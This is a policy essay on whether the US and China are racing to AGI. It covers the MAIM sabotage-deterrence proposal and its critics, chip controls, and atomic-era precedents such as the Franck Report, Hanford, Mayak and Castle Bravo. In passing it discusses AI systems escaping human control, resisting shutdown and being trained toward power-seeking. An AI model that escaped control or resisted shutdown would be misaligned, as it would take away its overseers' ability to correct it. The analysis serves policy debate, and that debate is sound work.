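
The same Chinese phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which has caused some confusion. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson, a researcher at Jamestown, an American think tank, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Much of his evidence fits the second meaning better, because it describes industrial policy, such as spreading general-purpose AI through factories and hospitals, rather than a race to surpass human intelligence.

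Some Chinese companies want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that his company exists partly to explore what AGI ultimately is. But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The companies' ambitions do not prove that China has a state AGI programme, any more than OpenAI's prove that the United States has one. The Chinese government could, however, take the companies over if it decided to start such a programme.

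The most striking evidence from the military is a full-page article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who teach at China's National Defense University, published it on 21 January 2025, two months after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the armed forces' first large-scale computer war-gaming system. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, but they spelled it out once and then used the English letters "AGI", which makes it fairly clear that they did not just mean general-purpose AI.

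Rong and Hu expected AGI to change war far more than cyberweapons had, partly because it would speed up science. They thought better intelligence could prevent some wars caused by miscalculation, but might make leaders overconfident. If AGI favoured the attacker, striking first would become the best defence, and countries would face a new security dilemma. They thought AGI would be a much weaker deterrent if it couldn't fire weapons on its own, but letting it do so would give a machine control over human lives. They asked whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and insisted that AI remain under human control. They urged readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack.

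Their article shows that at least some senior Chinese military thinkers took AGI seriously, including the possibility of losing control of it, but it contains no budget, deadline or proposal for a laboratory. Over the next year or so, Chinese military writing about AI turned mainly to practical matters such as buying systems, using DeepSeek's models and connecting AI to command networks. An army can want all of these without planning to build AGI, just as the Pentagon can put chatbots on two million desks without running a Manhattan Project for AGI.

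Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further, concluding in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on technology companies' role in the supposed race. Much of the lobbying comes from the industry. Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats, though they think some of today's lobbyists believe what they say. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

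Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he could not see into China's defence sector. A secret programme is possible, though a very large one would be hard to hide. Most of the evidence also dates from 2025 or early 2026, and the Chinese government may have changed its mind since then. China appears to have companies that want AGI, military officers who have thought about it, and a state that has so far prioritised other uses of AI. The United States has good reason to watch for a change, but little basis for treating a Chinese state race to AGI as an established fact.

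### How much the winner's government should count

Which country wins matters most if winning brings lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29, and theft or sabotage could keep the gap small. In that case, the winner could not dominate the country in second place. A government could still use AI to repress its own people, even if other states had better systems.

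Someone who does expect lasting dominance has to weigh an authoritarian victory against loss of control. Suppose that an American success is worth 1, loss of control is worth 0 and a Chinese success is worth v, somewhere between them. If p is the chance that the United States would be first and r is the chance of losing control whoever builds the system, the expected value is

(1 − r) × (p + (1 − p)v)

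Suppose also that racing raises p from 60 to 80 per cent, and that r is 5 per cent without a race. The numbers are invented, but they show how much extra risk a race could justify:

| Value of a Chinese success (v) | Racing is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control stays below |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 29% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 (nearly as good as an American success) | 7% |

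The worse a Chinese victory would be, the more risk an American government might accept. But its fear of China does not reduce that risk, and most of the people in the world would bear it without having voted for the government that took it. The calculation also leaves out war and assumes that an American success would be safe for democracy. If v is 0.5 and racing adds a 20 per cent chance that an American success ends in a dictatorship, also worth 0.5, racing is worthwhile only when the risk of losing control is below about 7 per cent. Without that added chance, the limit is 16 per cent.

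People disagree about what value v should have. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. His reasoning is strongest if people might one day overthrow the tyranny. Amodei fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. That would justify a lower v than Compton's comparison suggests, though perhaps not zero, since the people living under it would still be alive.

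Losing control of an AGI would be dangerous whichever nation led, and the same is largely true of war. Who leads matters more if the AGI obeys, because a working democracy is more likely than a one-party state to restrain the people in charge. That depends on courts, legislators and journalists knowing about the project while they can still stop it. A democracy would lose much of this advantage by running a secret military programme that reported only to the president, even if it still held elections.

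## Using force or denial to restrict AGI

Armed forces could work to stop AGI instead of building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known plan for doing so. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

### The case against a Manhattan Project

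Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote four months after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. They think such a project assumes that China would either accept permanent American dominance or stand by while the United States risked losing control of a system that could kill everyone. They expect China to do neither. Katzke and Futerman treat the same danger of attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use it as the basis for a system of deterrence.

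Even an unsuccessful project could cause a crisis. In one of their scenarios, the United States pulls ahead and keeps control of self-improving AI, but never reaches superintelligence or builds a new superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

Secrecy would also cause problems. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. A project that excluded all these researchers would drive talent abroad. It would also have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site, which could alarm China further.

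### How MAIM would work

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state knows that its rivals will disable any AI project that threatens their survival, so none of them starts one. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies learn what a rival's laboratories are doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the work, so that a new model turns out worse than its makers expected.
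3. Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads, and states threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper says that bombing would probably be unnecessary and that it is not advocating attacks on anyone. It compares its role to that of the analysts who described nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. But it goes beyond description by advising states to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects.

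"Superintelligence Strategy" considers mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, the default because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site before it opened.

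States would still have to work to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want states to build the largest ones far from cities, tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, and allow inspections. To protect a facility's secrets, an AI might one day inspect its code and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules.

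Their clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. They reject AGI as a trigger because a system could threaten national security without counting as AGI, for instance if it couldn't fold clothes. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. If relations improved, states might eventually allow a slow recursion under international supervision and share the benefits.

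### Limits on chips and model weights

Deterrence does little against terrorists, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose denying them advanced AI chips, which would be controlled like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, and owners would report each resale or move. The chips could detect their approximate location and shut down in a forbidden country. This would reduce smuggling but not end it.

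They want model weights secured well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, but not necessarily a superpower's best spies. They consider public release worse than theft by China, because nobody can recall published weights. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

American chip policy, by contrast, mainly targets China. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on military preparedness, former Pentagon official Mark Beall complains that American companies can lawfully let Chinese researchers use restricted chips through cloud services. He wants the policy to go further and require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Others doubt the policy itself, and a collection of expert views from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) treats whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips as an open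 question.

The argument for denying chips to rivals is that computing power explains much of a model's performance and that chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that officials can count. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation above 95 per cent between the computing power a model uses and its scores on standard tests. Denial can slow a rival, but officials may still not know how far the rival has got. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington by releasing R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than American frontier models.

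Denying China advanced chips may also make Taiwan less safe. The West depends on Taiwanese factories for its best AI chips, while China is investing heavily in its own. If China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Two AI policy researchers, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the two in seven respects and find MAIM weaker or more uncertain in all of them. The main differences are these:

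| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The destruction of the attacker's country | The failure of the rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After an attack begins | Before the rival succeeds |
| Whether it can see the trigger | Usually, because missile launches are visible | Often not, because research can look like ordinary work |
| Whether the damage lasts | Yes, on any scale that matters in a war | Perhaps not, because the rival can rebuild |
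| Whether both sides know the red line | Yes, for a nuclear attack | Not yet |
| Whether the technology could act on its own | A warhead cannot launch itself | An AI system might escape control |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a state does not need a force that can survive a first strike. The victim also does not need to know who sabotaged its project, since the risk of failure discourages it either way. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

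That answers some of the objections in the table, but the comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them. And although the victim's project fails no matter who attacked it, the victim's government might blame the wrong country and retaliate against that country.

### Seeing the trigger

Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest argument about visibility in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. Research also takes place at many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it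 is preparing a national cloud service.

Even with good intelligence, many alarms would be false if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that China has begun a forbidden project, and that American analysts would detect 90 per cent of real projects but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. If they raised false alarms in only 1 per cent of those years, the share would rise to about 83 per cent. This is why inspections, which could reduce false alarms, would help more than a larger arsenal of cyberattacks.

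Inspections are hard to get, though. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the plan is circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

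The proposed red line is also blurry, because a laboratory could hand its research over to AI gradually. Abecassis thinks a recursion is about the last point at which to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

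Everyone would notice a blackout, but an American laboratory might cross China's red line without either government being sure that it had. Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but limiting them would also delay useful AI that threatens nobody.

### Whether sabotage would stop anything

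A sabotaged laboratory can restore an earlier version of its model, and a country can replace a destroyed data centre. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could reach, according to Abecassis. The threat of a few months' delay seems unlikely to deter a government that expects the winner of the AGI race to dominate the world. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, and such a threat is far more likely to lead to war.

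Research can also disperse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that algorithms and chips would keep improving during a standoff, until frontier development no longer needed giant data centres. Deterrence would then have delayed development but not halted it permanently. In a reply below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated so that it stayed vulnerable. That is possible, but they would be giving up safer and perhaps cheaper arrangements to keep a rival's threat effective.

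The threat of attack may also give a state too little reason to stop its AGI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique from RAND, that the state loses the project whether it stops or carries on and is attacked. Stopping is somewhat better, because the state can still use its data centres for ordinary AI and avoids the danger of a wider conflict. But a state that thought it had a fair chance of evading sabotage might well continue.

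Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even then. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might choose slower methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it rejected every request for inspection and kept going, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the smaller claim that sabotage could slow and steer a race, but it doesn't establish that states would stay out of one.

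### Whether the threats could start a war

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the more drastic threats are credible, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker against an attempt to stop a single training run, which would require hitting far fewer targets than stopping a whole country's progress. He also warns that each side would study the other's work so anxiously that an ordinary advance could look like the start of an attack. He adds that Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy.

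Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader would have to consider that before ordering an attack on an American AI project. The leader might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk and not attack, in which case China's threat would fail to deter the United States. An attack might lead to the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

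Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Governments would fear each other's projects even without the doctrine, and would be safer if they had discussed their limits beforehand. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they see as the real aggression.

Abandoning MAIM would not make the fear go away, but a doctrine of sabotage adds to it. Intelligence agencies would prepare attacks in advance, and commanders would have plans ready to use. A government that discovered foreign hackers in a laboratory might not be able to tell whether they had come to watch, steal or destroy. If it guessed wrong, an operation meant to provide reassurance could start an escalation.

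Better security could make this worse. Barnett and Scher observe that such a standoff needs laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside and sabotage them. AI that repairs software could make laboratories secure against those states too. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if spying and hacking stopped working, states would have only missiles left to use. It reaches no overall verdict, since a race could also lead to nuclear war and nobody can say with confidence which danger is greater.

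### Talk of strikes in war colleges and capitals

Beall warned in his talk that people were already discussing such attacks, in "whispers in war colleges and military journals" and in louder calls from Silicon Valley to bomb data centres. He called this irresponsible and said it was "taking hold in capitals around the world". He also feared that states might assassinate leading AI scientists, fight over Taiwan's chip factories or threaten to release an uncontrolled AI.

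He gave no examples from particular governments, so his warning is evidence only of what a former official had heard. Still, such ideas have since been published in Washington. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers how AGI might change competition between the United States and China. He doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he also discusses sabotage and cyberattacks, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option.

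Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* that talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's close ties to official Washington and suggested that the idea might become policy. The newspaper took a think tank's list of options as a sign of hostile intent, which suggests that openly discussing a ladder of attacks may not calm both sides, although an editorial may not reflect what Chinese leaders believe.

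TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military systems offline. This is evidence that missiles can reach such buildings, but it doesn't show that a few strikes could end a great power's AI programme.

Beall wants the United States to deter attacks by speeding up its Golden Dome missile defence and preparing for raids on laboratories. Under MAIM, shielding American data centres this way could look like preparing a bid for dominance. He also wants a "grand bargain" with China, because he thinks the two countries can only survive an AGI race, not win it.

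### Resilience instead of threats

Two RAND proposals would make attacks less useful rather than threaten more of them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would keep investing in AI, watch China's progress closely, and disperse and protect its own data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy is intended to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win or slow the race.

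This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed. It suits a world in which AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, so that neither country faces sudden defeat. If an intelligence recursion gave one country a large lead within months, the other would have good reason to break its promise. Stronger data centres would also do little to prevent loss of control, since they would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one. Mazarr's plan includes work on controlling AI, but without a limit on development, that work would have to keep pace with the race.

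### Restraint that binds both sides

Restricting a rival can speed up work at home. *Against racing to AGI* says a racing state has two priorities: avoiding delays to its own work and slowing its competitor's. A government that cut off China's chips and set no limits on American companies would be following both. When chips are scarce, some that Chinese companies cannot buy will go to American laboratories. Officials may also argue that a lead won by denial is too valuable to waste on a pause. The restrictions also give China a new reason to hurry.

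A policy of sabotage creates demand for better AI, because a military that wants to break into foreign laboratories, or keep foreigners out of its own, will want the most capable hacking systems it can get. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state may train its systems to police and overpower rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control.

For MAIM to restrain the United States, the American military would have to accept China's ability to disable American projects. It would have to leave the largest data centres without special defences and let China verify what they were doing, perhaps even at centres used for secret work. If an American laboratory broke the agreed limits and China sabotaged it, commanders would have to refrain from massive retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions joint off-switches, which would let a rival help decide whether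 an American system kept running. These demands conflict with the NSA's existing task of helping protect advanced AI from foreign states.

The Pentagon would also have to give up any military use of AI that depended on crossing the line, even if its officers believed they could cross it safely. Its own restraint would not be enough, because private companies do most of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. The government would have to stop them before China felt obliged to. It used export controls against an American company in June 2026, which shows that it can act against a domestic developer. But *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends only light domestic rules, such as mandatory testing and legal liability for harm, and advises against licensing. Without a firm limit in American law, Chinese sabotage would be the main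 restraint on American companies.

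## What earlier military and scientific projects show

No AGI race has yet finished, so arguments about one rest largely on guesses about how officers, scientists and politicians would behave. The atomic bomb programmes of the 1940s and 1950s, and an American attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent machines for military use, give some evidence of how such people have behaved in the past.

### The scientists who warned about the bomb

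General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army. Companies such as DuPont built its factories, and physicists designed the bomb. The public and most of Congress knew nothing about it.

Many of the physicists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, but the work continued. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb, and that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also foresaw that a country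 afraid of being outgunned might strike first, which is what Katzke and Futerman now fear from a race to superintelligence.

The group wanted the United States to set off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries would. To enforce an agreement, inspectors could ration uranium ore or track every pound of it. The scientists thought that every great power would want such an agreement and that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent one, a situation game theorists would now call a trust dilemma. If the government thought an agreement was hopeless, they advised it to postpone even the demonstration, so that the arms race would start later and the American lead would be longer.

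The advice came too late, as a committee advising the secretary of war had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The secretary and his advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, found the Chicago group's case unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). Franck and his colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". A military censor reworded the phrase to remove the reference to tacticians and blotted out another sentence.

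Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation, which seems likely.

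These events support the worry about soldiers better than the worry about scientists. The Chicago scientists saw the political consequences clearly and asked for the country's highest leaders to decide, while better-placed scientists gave the opposite advice. Having an elected government in charge throughout did little to help, because the petition never reached the president. A protest by the staff of a secret AGI project could also fail to reach the country's leaders, unless the law entitled someone outside the chain of command to receive it.

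### What civilian control changed

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to write. It would have put a commission of soldiers and civilians in charge of atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Oppenheimer and other senior scientists supported it at first. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists did not, partly because they wanted to discuss their research freely again after the war. Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Groves, the project's director, thought it weak on security. He also objected to civilians having custody of the weapons, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

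McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the work to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that late amendments added heavy penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, which the scientists had not wanted. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman had hoped that the commission would be ready to carry out any international agreement on inspection at once, but no such agreement was reached.

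In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners agreed, but Truman overruled them in January 1950, and the commission carried out his decision. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967, while civilians ran the laboratories and factories that made them.

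This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that civilian control would bring restraint, since a civilian agency will help run a race if it answers to a president who wants to win it. But the law did have effects. Under Truman, the commission kept almost the whole stockpile in its own hands because officials feared that the armed forces might use it too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly all the weapons but still could not use them without the president's authority. The commission also gave opponents of the hydrogen bomb an official place to object, which Franck's group had lacked when a censor stopped it. A majority of the commission's members sided with the opponents, but the president overruled them.

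The 1946 settlement would be hard to copy for AGI. The government already owned the bomb factories and only had to decide which part of the government should run them, whereas AI laboratories belong to shareholders. Congress also settled the matter a year after Hiroshima, when the bomb's effects were clear to everyone. If AGI came quickly, a similar delay might leave the most important choices to whoever was in charge when it arrived.

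### Hanford and Mayak

Two plutonium plants provide the best historical test of the phrase "whichever nation led". Hanford, in Washington state, supplied an elected government, and Mayak, in the Ural Mountains, supplied a communist dictatorship. The technology was similar, and both governments were in a hurry.

In an interview published as the Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), the historian Kate Brown estimates that each plant released about 350 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, several times as much as the Chernobyl accident. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.) A review of her book in Physics World gives the figure as at least 200 million each. Brown calls the plants "disasters by design", since most of the pollution came from normal work. Her account covers waste that the plants put into trenches and wells as well as into rivers and the air, so similar totals do not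 mean that similar amounts reached people. The records of particular releases show a much larger difference:

| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The US Army, then the civilian commission, with DuPont and later General Electric as operators | The Soviet state |
| Heaviest routine releases | About 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, 1944–47 | More than 2.7 million curies of mixed waste into the River Techa, 1949–56 |
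| Best-known single release | The Green Run of 1949, a deliberate release of about 7,800 curies of iodine | The explosion of a waste tank in 1957, which released about 20 million curies, a tenth of which drifted away from the site |
| Evacuations | None during the Green Run | About 7,500 people from the riverside and 10,200 after the explosion |
| When details became public | From 1986 | From the early 1990s |

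The Mayak figures, converted into curies, come from *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). Most of the Hanford figures come from ACHRE, a presidential committee that in the 1990s investigated secret American radiation experiments.

Both plants polluted most in their early years, when they were rushing to make plutonium. Hanford released about 739,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1972, according to the National Park Service. About 93 per cent of it escaped in the first four years. At Mayak, about 98 per cent of the radioactivity that went directly into the Techa River was released between December 1949 and November 1951. Hanford's engineers knew they could reduce the iodine releases simply by letting the spent fuel cool for longer before dissolving it. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength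 every eight days, so waiting about three months would remove nearly all of it, but would also delay plutonium production.

Secrecy kept people living near the Hanford plutonium plant from protecting themselves. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, but Groves refused because it would ruin the project's security. In 1946 officials sent a biologist to local farms to check whether iodine was collecting in the thyroid glands of livestock. Using a false name, he posed as a Department of Agriculture expert and held his instrument to the animals' throats while security agents distracted the farmers. In the 1950s officials kept quiet about contaminated fish in the Columbia River because they feared bad publicity and thought the Soviet Union could use the contamination figures to work out Hanford's plutonium output.

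The Green Run shows how an arms race can lead a government to add deliberate risks to careless ones. After the first Soviet bomb test, the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium plants from the air, but Hanford's exhaust had become too clean to follow for more than two miles. The Air Force and the civilian commission agreed to make it dirtier. In December 1949 operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the exhaust scrubbers off. Nearly twice as much iodine came out as planners had predicted, and the weather held it close to the ground, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, Congress's investigators. Some animals' thyroids held 80 times the permitted level. Two officials later disagreed about whether the plant's operators or the Air Force had judged the weather good enough. Nobody warned the public, and those involved did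 not yet know that children would take in most of their iodine through milk.

The harm to outsiders was much worse in the Soviet Union. Villagers drank from the Techa, bathed in it and ate its fish, and for some time nobody told them about the waste. People who were later evacuated received average doses of 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, depending on the village, most of it before the authorities moved them. Natural sources give most people two or three millisieverts a year. The evidence of illness near Hanford is weaker. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* summarises a study of 3,440 people who might have been exposed there as children, which found little evidence that the iodine had caused extra thyroid cancers. Their average thyroid dose was 174 milligrays, which by the usual conversion equals about 7 millisieverts to the whole body. Many people who lived downwind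 do not believe such studies, which is understandable after four decades of official deception.

Some of the difference was luck, since the Columbia is an enormous, fast river and the Techa is a small one, but American institutions also contributed. Soon after the civilian commission took over in 1947, its safety advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer justified. By 1949 Hanford's daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. Peace and better filters helped, but the drop is still the best evidence in the atomic record that civilian control made people safer. Freedom-of-information requests later forced the government to release much of what it had hidden, but the American public learned the details only a few years before the Russian public did.

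Democracy was also weakest where the work took place. Richland, the town that housed Hanford's staff, had no elections and no private property. The federal government owned it and a company managed it. Brown says that Soviet planners copied Los Alamos, with its fence and passes. Families in both countries accepted these conditions in exchange for good houses, schools and wages, while soldiers, Soviet prisoners and American migrant workers did many of the dirtiest jobs. When people from the area around Hanford sued DuPont and General Electric, the companies replied that the government had been in charge of safety, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*. If an AGI project mixed state direction with private contractors, the contractors could give its victims the same reply.

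The history of the two plants solidly supports a modest version of the claim about AGI. Secrecy and haste led both an elected and an unelected government to endanger people who had no say, though the elected one did less damage and corrected itself sooner. This history provides no evidence about loss of control, because a plutonium plant cannot resist being shut down. The side effects of a secret AI project might also be harder to detect than radiation, which instruments can measure outside a plant.

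### The bomb that was too big

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. An army general commanded the operation, and a civilian physicist from Los Alamos was its scientific director, according to *Castle Bravo*, a study for the Pentagon (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). The United States governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations, and the islanders had no part in the decision.

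The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 megatons. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only the lighter one, about 40 per cent of the total, would react. Fast neutrons from the explosion also split the heavier form, which produced more fuel for fusion and more neutrons. Some of the best nuclear physicists in the world, working in their own field, had left out a reaction that more than doubled the size of the explosion.

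The mistake harmed people who had no part in the test. The explosion tore up a coral reef and spread it as radioactive ash over some 7,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of islanders who received excessive radiation at about 665. The military evacuated 236 of them, but only after two days, when much of the ash had already fallen. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55 per cent of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and its crew of 23, one of whom died that September.

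The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (National Security Archive, 2014) shows that the Navy had drawn that area to keep spies away, not to mark where fallout might land. American officials had planned to say little about the test, and the world found out because the sick fishermen sailed home. The officials then refused, for security reasons, to tell the men's doctors what was in the ash. They blamed the fallout on a change in the wind, although Kunkle and Ristvet's study traces it to the explosion itself. The civilian head of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a misleading press conference.

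The accident did not slow the programme, and the task force set off five more devices by the middle of May. When India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, replied that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union would use a moratorium to catch up. Opponents of an AI slowdown now make much the same argument about China. Getting a treaty against testing in the atmosphere took nine years and a worldwide protest movement.

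Castle Bravo is the most worrying of the atomic precedents for AGI. Its designers had good equations and had already tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger model will be able to do. Bravo's physicists could at least find the reaction they had missed and correct their next prediction, just as the US Navy learned from the loss of the Thresher. Developers who lost control of a superintelligence might not get a second chance. But AI companies train and test a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so they have more chances to notice a surprise while it is still small.

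### A military search for machine intelligence

The Pentagon has tried to create intelligent machines before. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. Japan had recently announced its "Fifth Generation" computing project, and fear of falling behind helped DARPA win funding from Congress. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose book *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest history of the programme, put the extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years.

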